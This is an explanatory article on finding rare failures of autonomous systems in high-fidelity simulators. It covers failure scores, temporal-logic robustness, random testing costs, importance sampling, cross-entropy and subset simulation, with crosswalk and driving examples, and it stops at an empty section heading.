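# Finding failures efficiently in high-fidelity simulators

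## Simulators, systems under test and failures

Simulation-based failure search means running an autonomous system many times in a simulator, under conditions that a search algorithm picks, to find situations in which the system fails. Developers of self-driving cars, aircraft collision-avoidance software and robots do this before deployment, when a failure wastes only computing time. But realistic simulators run slowly and good systems seldom fail, so a developer who just starts the simulator and waits may see no failures.

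### The parts of the problem

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) states the problem for any system in which software and physical machinery interact over time. The *system under test* can be a driving system, a controller, a robot's policy (the rule, often a neural network, that turns observations into actions) or a software agent. It operates in a simulated environment, with whatever roads, weather and people the tester has put there. A *run* is one complete simulation, from a chosen start to an outcome.

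The tester can influence a run before or during it. *Scenario parameters* are numbers the tester fixes beforehand, such as a pedestrian's speed and starting point. *Disturbances* are anything the tester changes during the run. Stanford AI Lab's introduction to the field gives sensor noise, the behavior of other road users and the weather as examples. We write x for all of these choices together. If x determines every random element in the simulation, the same x always produces the same run, so the tester can replay a failure as often as needed.

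Some choices of x are common in real use and others almost never happen. A *disturbance model*, p(x), is a probability distribution that gives the likelihood of each x in real use. Experts can write one down, or engineers can fit one to recorded data, but either kind may be crude. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) modeled a pedestrian's acceleration at each time step as a bell curve centered on zero, so the simulated pedestrian on average holds course whatever the car does. A real pedestrian might notice the car and react, and the paper lists attention and the vehicle's position among the factors a better model would include.

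Most methods in this field treat the system under test as a *black box*, meaning that the tester supplies x and watches what happens without using the system's internals. White-box methods use the internals and can sometimes prove that no failure exists. Corso and colleagues consider such proofs practical for small neural networks but not for networks with millions or billions of parameters, which leaves testing as the only feasible option for many large systems.

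### What a high-fidelity simulator computes

At each time step, a high-fidelity driving simulator simulates the camera images and laser-scanner readings that the car's sensors would produce. The developer's full software runs on that data, from detecting objects to planning a path to issuing the braking command. A physics model then calculates how the car's brakes, tires and body respond, and the cycle repeats. *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (2021) uses a simulator of this kind, NVIDIA's DriveSim.

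A low-fidelity simulator leaves most of this out. The one that Koren and colleagues built for their 2019 experiments generates no images. It takes the pedestrian's true position and velocity, adds some noise, smooths the result with a simple tracking filter and passes it to the driving software. That software is a standard formula for following traffic at a safe distance, modified so that the car reacts to the nearest pedestrian in the road as it would to a car ahead. All of this takes very little computation. But a simulator without an object detector cannot show that the detector misses people in dark clothing, and its simplifications can also produce spurious failures that would not occur in a better simulator.

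Rich sensors also restrict what the tester can choose. In a simple simulator, the tester can easily pick a sensor reading directly, such as a distance with an error of 0.3 m. *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody can sample a valid stream of realistic camera images without running the simulation, because the images depend at every moment on where the system is. Its method is to choose a whole environment, meaning every variable outside the system that can affect it, and let the simulator generate the images.

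### A car approaches a crosswalk

In an example scenario, a car approaches a crosswalk at 11.2 m/s (25 miles per hour), the cruising speed that Koren and colleagues used in their 2019 experiments. Three scenario parameters vary: the speed of the car, the speed of the pedestrian, and the distance between the car and the crosswalk when the pedestrian steps into the car's path. If the driving system takes 0.5 s to react and then brakes at 7 m/s², the car covers 11.2 × 0.5 = 5.6 m before it starts braking and another 11.2² / (2 × 7), or about 9.0 m, while braking. It needs about 14.6 m to stop.

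So failure is unavoidable at some settings. If somebody steps out 10 m ahead at a walking pace of 1.0 m/s, no driving software with this delay and these brakes can stop the car in time. The other parameters change which step-out distances are safe. At 13 m/s the car needs about 18.6 m to stop, so some distances that were safe at the lower speed now lead to a collision. A fast pedestrian can make a shorter distance safe. If the car's path is 2 m wide, someone running at 3.5 m/s clears it in 0.6 s, while the car takes nearly a second to cover the 10 m.

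Published scenario descriptions resemble this one. *Towards an Ontology for Scenario Definition for the Assessment of Automated Vehicles* (2020) includes a crossing in which the pedestrian starts walking at a steady 1 m/s when the car is 2.5 s away. At 11.2 m/s, the car is then 28 m away, nearly twice its stopping distance, and it passes without trouble. The failures occur at other values of the same parameters.

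### Failure events and failure scores

A careless definition of failure wastes the search. Koren and colleagues counted every collision as a failure. In two of their three crosswalk scenarios, the search then found collisions that they blamed on the pedestrian, and from which a designer could learn nothing about improving the car. In the other scenario, the car was at fault because its software ignored anyone who had not yet left the curb. They concluded that only collisions for which the car is responsible should count as failures, but this requires a formal model of blame on the road, which they left to later work.

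A yes-or-no event also gives a search no guidance until it finds the first failure. Searches therefore use a *failure score*, a number that measures how close a run came to failure. For collisions, a common choice is the miss distance, the smallest distance between the car and the pedestrian during the run. A search that keeps changes that reduce the miss distance will move toward collisions even before it finds one.

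For requirements more complicated than "do not collide", testers often use temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. The variety for measured quantities such as distances and speeds is signal temporal logic, and Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, are a standard reference for turning its formulas into a score, the *robustness* of a run. The recipe builds up from small pieces:

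- A threshold such as "distance at least 1 m" gives, at each instant, the measured value minus the threshold.
- "Always" takes the smallest of these values over time, and "eventually" takes the largest.
- "And" takes the smaller of two values, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign.

The definition has been stable. *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control* (2020) and *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) both start from these rules.

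For the crosswalk, take the requirement "always at least 1 m away from the pedestrian". Its robustness is the smallest value that (distance − 1 m) reaches during the run. A positive score means that the car kept the rule, and a negative score means that it broke it. With the car at 11.2 m/s and the pedestrian at 1.0 m/s, the step-out distance alone decides the result:

| Pedestrian steps out at | Smallest distance | Failure score | Outcome |
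|---|---|---|---|
| 28 m | 13.4 m | +12.4 | safe |
| 16.0 m | 1.4 m | +0.4 | safe, but close |
| 15.3 m | 0.7 m | −0.3 | failure without contact |
| 10 m | 0 m | −1.0 | collision |

Elimelech and colleagues explain robustness as how much one could perturb a run before it violates the requirement. For example, a score of +0.4 means that the distance could be 0.4 m smaller at every instant and the car would still meet the requirement.

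The score has weaknesses that matter to a search. It depends only on the worst instant of a run, so a change anywhere else leaves it the same, and it can jump or bend sharply as the worst instant shifts. Corso and colleagues add that when a requirement combines quantities on different scales, the one with the larger numbers can dominate. Under the 1 m rule, every collision scores −1.0, whether the car touches the pedestrian at walking speed or hits at 11 m/s, so a tester who cares about severity has to include it in the requirement.

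### Three different tasks

People often use "finding failures" to refer to three tasks that have different answers and call for different methods. *Falsification* means finding any run that ends in failure. A harder task is to find the most likely failure, the failing x with the highest p(x). The third task is to estimate the *failure probability*, the chance that a run drawn from the disturbance model ends in failure.

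The crosswalk example shows the difference. The car's speed stays at 11.2 m/s and the pedestrian's at 1.0 m/s, and for illustration we assume that the step-out distance is normally distributed with a mean of 40 m and a standard deviation of 8 m. The car breaks the 1 m rule whenever the pedestrian steps out less than about 15.6 m away.

A falsifier can stop as soon as it finds any failure, such as the one at 5 m. That result is of little use to engineers, since nobody expects a car to stop in 5 m. The most likely failure lies just under 15.6 m, where the probability density is about 135 times as high as at 5 m. This failure is more useful to know because it shows the distance below which the car can no longer stop in time. The failure probability is the whole area under the curve below 15.6 m, which is about 0.0011, or one run in 900. The most likely failure alone isn't enough to calculate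 this probability, and a system with many unlikely failures can be more dangerous than one with a single likely failure.

Falsification also needs no disturbance model p(x), whereas an estimate of the failure probability can be no better than the p(x) it uses. If the mean step-out distance is 45 m instead of 40 m, the failure probability drops almost tenfold, to about 0.00012, but the failure at 5 m is still a failure.

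The appropriate task depends on the system. In Stanford HAI's *How AI Is Making Autonomous Vehicles Safer* (2022), Anthony Corso, the survey's lead author, associates plain falsification with the most risk-averse industries, such as aviation, where the hope is that a long search will find no failures. For a car in city traffic, finding a failure is too easy, because "you can always find some pathological situation" that ends in a crash, so it is more useful to look for likely failures. But of the nine tools Corso counted, seven offered only falsification, one could look for the most likely failure, and one could estimate failure probabilities.

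A search for the most likely failure needs a score that includes likelihood. Corso and colleagues describe a two-stage search that lowers the failure score while the run is safe and raises the run's likelihood, p(x), once it fails. They also give a simpler score that may be easier to optimize, the failure score minus a multiple of p(x) chosen by the tester. If the multiple is too large, the search settles on ordinary runs that don't fail.

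### Whole situations and altered pixels

Readers who know machine learning will have met "adversarial examples" in another form. *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019), a post from the AI company DeepMind, shows a photograph of a sloth that an image classifier labels correctly with more than 99% confidence. When each pixel is changed by at most 0.0078, which is too little for a person to see, the classifier is equally confident that the picture shows a race car.

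That kind of test works because the change is tiny. The picture still shows a sloth, so any other label is an error. A searcher in a simulator chooses a whole situation, including where the pedestrian stands, how fast the car is going and what the weather is like. A new situation has no earlier label, but the outcome of the run shows whether the system failed. In Koren and colleagues' set-up, the simulator returns, after every time step, the probability of what just happened and a flag for whether a collision has occurred. If the failure event is defined properly, no human has to judge the result.

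Kohli and colleagues also give an example of this wider kind. They tested agents that navigate three-dimensional mazes and match human performance on average. The agents almost never failed in random mazes. But when the researchers searched for mazes on which the agents did badly, they found some in which an agent failed nearly every time, even after they removed many of the walls. These mazes were simple enough that a person would call them easy, and the average score had not revealed the problem.

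### Where the question arose

Engineering work on this subject began with aircraft and later extended to cars. Adaptive stress testing, which Koren and colleagues applied to the crosswalk, was first used to test an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Some aviation failures are easy to express in temporal logic. Corso and colleagues give the example of a rule that two aircraft must never be within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other at the same time.

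In AI safety, a similar idea came from a different worry, that a learned system might behave well throughout training and then do something catastrophic in a situation that training never covered. In his 2016 essay "Red teams", the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed that developers set an adversary to construct such situations in advance, so that the system can fail and learn from the failure without causing harm. DeepMind's 2019 post took up the same problem for agents trained by trial and error, starting from the premise that even very small failure probabilities are unacceptable where a single mistake can have large consequences. Kohli and colleagues also warned that a weak adversary creates a false sense of security. Many image classifiers had looked robust until someone attacked them with a stronger method, which reduced their accuracy to essentially zero.

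Two works give an overview of the field. Corso and colleagues' survey groups the algorithms into optimization, path planning, reinforcement learning and importance sampling, and also covers ways to break a large problem into smaller ones. *Algorithms for Validation* (MIT Press, 2026), a 442-page textbook, is newer and broader. According to Penguin Random House's description, it begins with how to formulate a validation problem, then covers falsification, estimating failure probabilities, formal methods for working out which states a system can reach, explainability, and monitoring a system while it runs.

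## Why richer simulators make the search expensive

The computing time for a failure search is the number of runs multiplied by the time each run takes. A more realistic simulator takes longer per run because the computer has more to calculate at every time step. It also tends to need more runs, because it has more things to vary and because, as Corso and colleagues note, this kind of testing often comes late in development, when failures can be extremely rare.

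### How many runs random testing needs

Random testing draws runs from the disturbance model until one fails. If each run fails with probability P, the first failure comes after 1/P runs on average, which is 100,000 runs for a system that fails once in 100,000. Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026), in *SimFusion*, measured an average of about 30 seconds per high-fidelity test in an emergency-braking scenario and 320 seconds in a highway scenario. At those speeds, 100,000 runs on one machine would take about 35 days for the braking scenario and about a year for the highway scenario. Even after that many runs, the chance of having seen no failure is about 37%.

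Estimating the failure probability takes far more runs. Suppose that n runs produce k failures, so the estimate is k/n. A single run counts as 1 if it fails and 0 if it doesn't, which gives it a variance of P(1 − P). The average of n independent runs then has a standard error of √(P(1 − P)/n). Dividing by P gives the error as a fraction of the quantity being estimated:

relative error = √((1 − P)/(nP)) ≈ 1/√(nP)

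Since nP is the expected number of failures, the precision depends almost entirely on how many failures the tester has collected. A relative error of 10% requires about 100 failures, and at one failure per 100,000 runs that means 10 million runs. Halving the error takes four times as many runs.

| Goal, when P = 1 in 100,000 | Runs | At 30 s each | At 320 s each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One failure, on average | 100,000 | 35 days | 1 year |
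| 95% chance of at least one failure | 300,000 | 104 days | 3 years |
| Failure probability to within 10% (one standard error) | 10 million | 9.5 years | 101 years |

The same calculation became well known through road testing. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, estimated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to establish their fatality rate. It assumed a true rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the figure for American drivers in 2013. Estimating that rate to within 20% at 95% confidence requires observing about (1.96/0.20)² = 96 deaths, which would take about 8.8 billion miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 400 years. At the time, Google's fleet of 55 cars had covered about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test-driving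 alone and would need other methods.

The same formula applies to simulated driving, so with a fixed amount of computing time, a more realistic simulator gives a less precise estimate. *A Survey on Safety-Critical Driving Scenario Generation* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes errors due to an inaccurate model from errors due to limited sampling. A better model reduces the first kind, but reducing the second requires more runs. In 35 days, a tester can complete 100,000 runs that take 30 seconds each, or about 9,400 that take 320 seconds. For a system that fails once in 1,000 runs, the relative error is 10% with the faster simulator and 33% with the slower one. The slower simulator is worth using only if the faster one's inaccuracy shifts the estimated failure rate by more than about a third.

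### What one run costs

The fastest driving simulators produce no sensor data. They give the driving policy a list of positions and speeds, and move cars by a simple formula. Developers measure their speed in agent steps per second, where one agent step moves one road user forward by one time step. According to *SceneFactory* (2026), one such simulator, GPUDrive, peaks at 2.3 million agent steps per second on one graphics processor (GPU), and runs at 200,000 to 500,000 when a policy under training controls the cars. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) added camera views that show every vehicle and pedestrian as a plain box, and their simulator ran at 50,000 agent steps per second.

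Simulators this fast are less realistic. *CaRL* (2025) describes them as approximations of slower simulators, with some functions removed, and recommends training a policy in the approximation and then evaluating it on the original benchmark. A simulator can also be slow for reasons unrelated to realism. In the *SceneFactory* tests, MetaDrive reached only about 1,400 agent steps per second, limited by Python code that handled the cars one at a time.

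In highly realistic simulators, a single step can take more than a second. In *FlashDrive*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model with 10 billion parameters, in NVIDIA's sensor-level simulator AlpaSim. Each step took 1,150 milliseconds, including the driving model, the path calculation and the image rendering. If the car makes ten decisions per second, a 20-second scene takes 230 seconds to simulate. In a separate measurement, the driving model alone took 717 milliseconds per frame. Much of the simulation time may therefore come from the system under test, and a faster renderer would not reduce that part.

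Li and colleagues reduced the step to 463 milliseconds by reusing earlier computations, skipping some calculations and storing numbers less precisely. But these shortcuts changed how the car drove. Over 100 recorded scenes, the collision rate fell from 0.19 to 0.15, while the wrong-lane score worsened from 0.45 to 0.51. The difference in collision rate could be chance, since the relative error on 19 collisions is about 20%. Still, the accelerated model's failures are useful to a developer only if the original fails in the same ways, or if the accelerated model is the one that will go on the road. A model that collides in roughly one scene in five also doesn't need a clever search, because its failures can be found within minutes without one.

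Generating the images has become much faster. Neural simulators either reconstruct recorded scenes or generate new video with a trained model. *SimULi* (Turki, Wu and colleagues, 2025) renders camera and laser-scanner data from reconstructed scenes in real time, 10 to 20 times faster than methods that trace individual rays of light. The video-generating simulator in *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) produces 68 frames per second for one camera on one GB300 GPU, more than twice real time. With four cameras it drops to 12 frames per second on the same hardware, so 20 seconds of driving takes 50 seconds to generate, not including the time needed to run the driving model. *FlowSim* (2026) still describes generating sensor data, and processing it again through the car's perception network, as a substantial computational burden in this kind of testing.

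Outside driving, physics can take up most of the computing time. *Contact-Stable Deformable Tissue Simulation Using Implicit Integration and Live-Pose Grasp Constraints* (2026) describes a simulator for testing surgical robots on soft organs. In one version, the small physics steps needed to keep the tissue stable took between 64% and 72% of the computing time. Another version, running on an H100 GPU, simulated the organs alone at about a tenth of real time. A full episode with robot arms and rendering ran at 0.007 times real time, so one minute of surgery took about 2.4 hours. At that speed, 100,000 one-minute runs would take 27 years on one GPU.

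### What makes a guided search difficult

Random testing needs the same number of runs with 3 scenario parameters as with 3,000, as long as P is the same, because its formula has no term for the number of parameters. A guided search aims to use fewer runs by learning where failures lie, and the difficulty of learning this depends heavily on the number of parameters.

Testing the crosswalk scenario from the previous section at ten values of each of its three parameters takes 10³ = 1,000 runs, or about eight hours at 30 seconds each. With ten parameters, the same grid has 10 billion points and would take about 9,500 years. Liu and Feng (2022), in a preprint on the "curse of rarity", give the general rule that approximating a function of d variables to within an error ε takes on the order of (1/ε)^d evaluations if all we know about the function is a limit on how steeply it changes. Choosing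 a disturbance at every time step makes d very large. Ten seconds at ten steps per second gives 100 choices, and even if a pedestrian can only speed up, slow down or hold steady at each step, there are 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, possible sequences.

A realistic simulator adds weather, lighting, clothing and road surfaces to this list. A tester can leave them out when testing the planning software, which needs only the paths of other road users. Ding and colleagues point out that testing perception requires images or laser scans. These depend on nearly everything in the scene.

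A guided search also needs a score that changes as scenarios get closer to failure, but a failure score can be as uninformative as a plain pass or fail. Suppose that a pedestrian steps out 20 m ahead of the car in the crosswalk example, and that the searcher varies how dark the pedestrian's clothes are. The car needs 14.6 m to stop, so it stops 5.4 m short of the pedestrian and scores +4.4 under the 1 m rule. If the detector misses only the darkest 1% of clothing, the score stays at +4.4 over the other 99% of the range and then drops to −1.0, so the searcher can't tell from the safe runs that darker clothing is more dangerous.

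The score can even lead the search away from real failures. When the car drives past someone waiting on the curb 1.2 m from its path, the run scores +0.2, although nothing is wrong. A search that selects for low scores will generate more pedestrians waiting at the curb and stop trying dark clothing, where the real failure is.

A tester also cannot always replay a run exactly, because some driving models choose their path partly at random. In the tests by Li and colleagues, a single path sampled from Alpamayo 1.5 was on average 1.7 m from the recorded one, while the best of six samples for the same images was 0.8 m away. If a scenario leads to a crash in one repeat out of five, a search that tries it once will usually mark it as safe. It takes 14 repeats to have a 95% chance of catching the crash, or about 75 minutes at 320 seconds each. Random testing doesn't have this problem, because the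 randomness becomes part of the failure probability.

### The limits of running simulations in parallel

With 1,000 machines, random testing finishes 100,000 runs of 30 seconds each in 50 minutes, but it still uses 833 machine-hours. At 320 seconds per run, it uses about 8,900 machine-hours.

Running more simulations at once on each machine helps only up to a point. *CosFly* (2026) measured how quickly copies of the driving simulator CARLA could render recorded paths on one GPU with 48 gibibytes of memory. One copy rendered 1.07 frames per second, four together rendered 2.55, and six rendered 2.68, only 5% more than four. Each copy used about 7.7 gibibytes, so six was the practical limit.

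Splitting one run across several GPUs wastes some of their capacity. On 16 GPUs, the four-camera version of *NVIDIA OmniDreams* reaches 105 frames per second, less than nine times its speed on one. Sixteen separate runs, each on its own GPU, would produce about 192 frames per second in total. Splitting makes sense when a person needs to watch in real time, but a tester with thousands of runs is better off giving each run its own GPU.

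A guided search also has to wait for results before it can choose its next runs. A search of 500 rounds at 320 seconds each takes about 44 hours, no matter how many machines the tester rents. When the runs in a round differ in length, the machines that finish early may sit idle until the slowest is done.

### The curse of rarity

Neural networks cope well with many variables, but Liu and Feng (2024) argue in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* that rare events undermine machine learning too. To train a network, whether it drives the car or tries to make the car crash, the developer runs a batch of examples and uses them to estimate the gradient, which shows how to adjust the network's parameters. If only one run in 100,000 is safety-critical, nearly all the runs in a batch carry no useful information about safety, but every run still adds noise to the estimate.

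The paper's theorem compares two estimates of the gradient from the same runs. One averages the contributions of all the runs, and the other does the same after setting those of ordinary runs to zero. The theorem assumes that the contributions of ordinary runs average to zero, so both estimates are correct on average. If ordinary and critical runs also have contributions of the same typical size, the variance of the first estimate is at least 1/P times that of the second, where P here is the share of runs that are critical. If one run in 100,000 is critical, the variance is at least 100,000 times as large.

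Liu and Feng describe this as a variance that grows exponentially with rarity, which they measure in powers of ten. Under their equal-size assumption, however, the noise in the plain average hardly changes as critical runs become rarer, while the signal shrinks in proportion to P. The number of runs needed to make the signal stand out therefore grows roughly as 1/P² for the plain average and as 1/P for the filtered one, or 10 billion against 100,000 in this example. Even with filtering, someone still has to find the critical runs. Liu and Feng also acknowledge that the equal-size assumption is most plausible at the start of training, when the network's parameters are random.

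Deciding which runs count as critical is also hard. According to the 2022 preprint, crashes alone are not enough, because a network also has to learn from near misses. It also describes why rarity and high dimensionality are hard to handle together. Statistical methods for rare events can lose efficiency exponentially as the number of variables grows, so most driving tests that use them cover short scenes with few road users. Deep learning can handle many variables but struggles when the events are rare. The informative events also become rarer as the system gets safer.

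### Why no method is faster in general

A mathematical proof could in principle replace all of these runs, but verifying neural networks is hard. Many networks are built from ReLUs, units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Once we fix which units are on and which are off, the network is a linear function and a computer can check it quickly. But n units have up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns, which is about 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues, who built the verification program Reluplex, proved that deciding whether such a network can violate a simple property is NP-complete. A method that was fast on every such network could therefore be used to solve a huge class of difficult problems quickly, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. The result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't rule out verifying a particular network. A proof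 about a full driving test would also have to cover the renderer and the physics engine.

For a tester who can only run the system and watch, a simpler argument sets a limit. Divide the possible scenarios into a million cells, of which 10 contain failures, and suppose that:

- every arrangement of the 10 failing cells is equally likely
- a run reveals whether its own cell fails and nothing about any other cell
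- the tester has no other information about the system.

Each remaining cell is then equally likely to contain a failure after any number of safe runs, so no rule for choosing the next cell can beat picking one at random. The 10 failing cells divide the 999,990 safe ones into 11 stretches of equal average length, and the search has to get through one stretch before it reaches a failure. That takes 1,000,001/11, or about 91,000, tries on average. Random testing that may repeat cells needs 100,000, so avoiding repeats saves only 9% of the tries.

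Real systems don't satisfy these premises. In the crosswalk example with the car at 11.2 m/s and the pedestrian at 1.0 m/s, every step-out distance below about 15.6 m leads to a failure and every longer one is safe. A tester who assumes there is a single boundary can start with the range from 0 to 64 m, halve it with each run, and locate the boundary to within 10 cm in ten runs. That speed depends on the assumption. If the detector also has a blind spot between 22 and 23 m, the assumption is wrong and the search can miss the blind spot completely.

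Each of the main remedies relies on an assumption of this kind:

- Rare-event sampling assumes that runs that came close to failing resemble runs that fail.
- Learned adversaries rely on a score that rewards partial progress, and on tricks that work in more than one situation.
- Surrogate models need nearby scenarios to behave alike.
- Failure predictors trained on weaker versions of a system assume that the versions fail alike.
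- Multi-fidelity searches assume that the cheap and expensive simulators agree, or at least that they disagree in predictable places.

A tester can limit the damage if the assumption is wrong by drawing every second run at random from the disturbance model. The search then needs on average at most about twice as many runs as random testing to find its first failure, however badly the guided runs perform.

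## Sampling methods for rare failures

In random testing, nearly all runs cover situations that the system handles well. Rare-event sampling puts more runs into dangerous situations, then corrects for this bias to estimate the failure probability under the original disturbance model p(x).

### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, the tester draws runs from a second distribution, the *proposal* q(x), which makes failures more common than they are in real use. Each failure then counts as its *weight*, p(x)/q(x), instead of as 1. If the proposal produces some scenario 50 times as often as real use does, a failure in that scenario counts as 1/50. For n runs x₁, …, xₙ drawn from q, the estimate is

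P̂ = (1/n) Σ F(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where F(x) is 1 if the run fails and 0 if it doesn't. The estimate is right on average because the q in the weight cancels the q that generated the runs:

∫ F(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · q(x) dx = ∫ F(x) p(x) dx = P

The cancellation works only if q(x) is above zero wherever a failure is possible under p. A failure that the proposal can never produce drops out of the integral, and the estimate is too low.

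In the crosswalk example, the step-out distance had a mean of 40 m and a standard deviation of 8 m, and the car failed below 15.6 m, about once in 900 runs. If the tester moves the mean to 15.6 m and keeps the standard deviation, half of the runs fail. A failure at 15.6 m has a weight of about 0.0096, and a failure at 10 m, which is much less likely in real use, has a weight of about 0.0011. Estimating the failure probability to within 10% (one standard error) then takes about 350 runs, compared with about 87,000 for random testing.

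An even better proposal is q*(x) = F(x)p(x)/P, which produces only failures and gives each one the weight P, so a single run gives the exact answer. But to write q* down, the tester would have to know which scenarios fail and the value of P, which the test is meant to find. Practical methods approximate q* from the results of earlier runs, though a tester can also build a proposal from a trained failure predictor or adjust it using runs of a lower-fidelity simulator.

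### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method starts from the disturbance model and moves the proposal toward the failures in rounds:

1. Draw a batch of scenarios from the current proposal, for example 1,000, and run them.
2. Sort the runs by failure score and keep the worst 10%. Corso and colleagues report that testers often keep between 1% and 20%.
3. Refit the proposal to the runs kept, counting each in proportion to its weight. For a normal distribution, this means taking their weighted mean and standard deviation.
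4. Repeat until the worst 10% are all failures. Refit once more, to the failures alone, then draw a new batch and apply the formula above.

Cross-entropy measures how poorly one distribution approximates another, and the refit in step 3 picks the proposal that best approximates the distribution of likely failures. The weights keep the proposal from shifting toward severe but improbable cases. *Algorithms for Efficient Validation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, 2021) omits the weights in its basic version, which suits a tester who only wants to find failures.

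At the crosswalk, the worst 10% of runs in the first batch are those where the pedestrian steps out less than about 30 m away. The refit moves the mean from 40 m to about 26 m. The next two rounds move it to about 19 m and then 13.5 m, where roughly 85% of runs fail.

According to Moss, the method assumes that each batch is large enough to show the shape of the failure score and that the first proposal is wide enough to cover the region that matters. If runs are few and the score has many local low points, the method can settle on the wrong one. It also throws away most of each batch. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (Gao and Karniadakis, 2025) starts from an improved version of the method, which replaces the sharp cut-off with a smooth one so that every run contributes to the refit.

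### Subset simulation

Subset simulation splits one rare event into a chain of more common ones, without fitting a proposal distribution. It sets a series of thresholds on the failure score, each closer to failure than the last. The failure probability is the chance of passing the first threshold, times the chance of passing the second for runs that have passed the first, and so on. For example, a probability of one in a million can be split into six steps, each with a probability of one in ten.

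The tester first makes 1,000 ordinary random runs and sets the first threshold so that the worst 100 pass it. Each of these 100 starts a Markov chain, a sequence in which every new scenario is a small random change to the one before. If the change makes the scenario less likely under p, the chain accepts it only with probability p(new)/p(old). The simulator runs each accepted scenario, and the chain keeps it only if it passes the threshold. If the new scenario fails either check, the old one counts again. Nine steps in each chain bring the total back to 1,000 scenarios, all past the first threshold and in roughly the proportions that p gives them. The worst 100 of these set the second threshold.

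Six steps take 1,000 + 5 × 900 = 5,500 runs. If the samples were independent, each step would have a relative variance of 0.9/(0.1 × 1,000) = 0.009. The variances of the six steps would add up to 0.054, for a relative error of about 23%. Random testing needs about 18.5 million runs for the same precision. At 30 seconds per run on one machine, random testing would take nearly 18 years, compared with 46 hours for the six steps.

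However, the samples in a chain are not independent, because each one either repeats the previous sample or changes it slightly. If correlation makes 1,000 samples only as informative as 333 independent ones, the error rises to about 40%. Too few samples per step can make the estimate badly inaccurate, according to *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025). Extra machines can run the 100 chains in parallel, but the nine steps within each chain must run in order, so the example takes at least as long as 46 consecutive runs.

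### Tests on driving software, rockets and race cars

In *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019) tested OpenPilot, a commercial driver-assistance system, in the CARLA simulator. They used multilevel splitting, which works on the same principle as subset simulation and goes back to a 1951 paper by Kahn and Harris on particle transmission. Each run put OpenPilot on a highway with five other vehicles for up to ten seconds. They varied the weather, the starting positions and speeds, and the other drivers' behavior. Each run was scored by its smallest time to collision, and a score under 0.1 seconds counted as a failure.

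OpenPilot failed about once in 10,000 runs, or once in 1,250 miles. For failures this rare, splitting reduced the variance of the estimate by up to a factor of 10 compared with the same number of random runs. The simple formula above gives a factor of about 75, assuming steps of one in ten and no correlation. Correlated chains probably explain part of the gap. For events more common than one in 1,000, random testing was more efficient.

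Norden and colleagues then trained a normalizing flow on the failures that splitting had found. A normalizing flow is a neural network that transforms a simple distribution into a complicated one whose density it can calculate, so it can serve as a proposal. Compared with random testing, this reduced the variance by a factor of about 100, even when random testing received extra runs to match the computation used in the splitting stage.

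The failures fell into four groups, divided by sun or rain and by low or high relative speed. In one crash, low sun blinded the camera, and the perception software correctly output high uncertainty about the position of the car ahead. The planning software made poor use of that uncertainty estimate and accelerated into the car. Testing either component alone would not have revealed the problem. Most cars with OpenPilot also have radar, which CARLA did not simulate at the time, so some of these crashes might not happen on the road.

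Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, replaced the hard thresholds with a gradual penalty. At stage k, their method samples from

ρₖ(x) = p(x) · exp(−βₖ · g(x))

where g(x) is how far the run is from failing, or zero if it fails. As βₖ grows, safe runs fade out and only failures remain. The method needs to know how much total probability each stage loses, and bridge sampling estimates this from the samples on both sides. It averages √(ρₖ/ρₖ₋₁) over the samples from stage k − 1 and divides by the average of √(ρₖ₋₁/ρₖ) over the samples from stage k. The estimate is accurate if the two stages overlap well, so the method uses normalizing flows to reshape them until they do. It also uses gradients, which show how the score changes with each parameter, to steer its Markov chains.

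On each problem, every method had the same budget, between 50,000 and 100,000 runs. The table gives the typical relative error over ten trials, calculated from the mean-square errors in the paper. For the two race cars, this error includes only the spread between trials, because the true failure rate was uncertain.

| System | Fails about once in | Random testing | Splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
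|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket landing, design 1 | 43,000 runs | 105% | 18% | 10% |
| Rocket landing, design 2 | 4,200 runs | 29% | 12% | 9% |
| Mountain car | 63,000 runs | 49% | 74% | 31% |
| Race car, driver 1 | 40,000 runs | 104% | 101% | 48% |
| Race car, driver 2 | 105,000 runs | 98% | 90% | 35% |

Splitting easily handled the rocket problem's 100 parameters, which described gusts of wind. It did worse than random testing on the mountain car, a simple task in which a car has to build up speed to climb a hill. The failures there occupy a thin, curved region in which Markov chains move slowly. Other researchers had proved that the car's controller succeeds from every starting position if the car starts at rest, but Sinha and colleagues found failures when they gave the car a tiny random starting speed.

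Neural bridge sampling was the most accurate in all five cases, but it needs gradients. The race-car simulator does not provide gradients because it contains a rendering engine, so the researchers estimated them with a surrogate model. Testers with a high-fidelity driving simulator will usually have the same problem. The race-car runs also took up to a minute each, so even 50,000 of them could take 35 days on one machine.

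More recent work has tested tougher systems. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports rare failures in a commercial self-driving truck system where random testing had found none. It uses adaptive stress testing and diffusion-based failure sampling, which trains a generative model to produce failures.

### Missed failure modes

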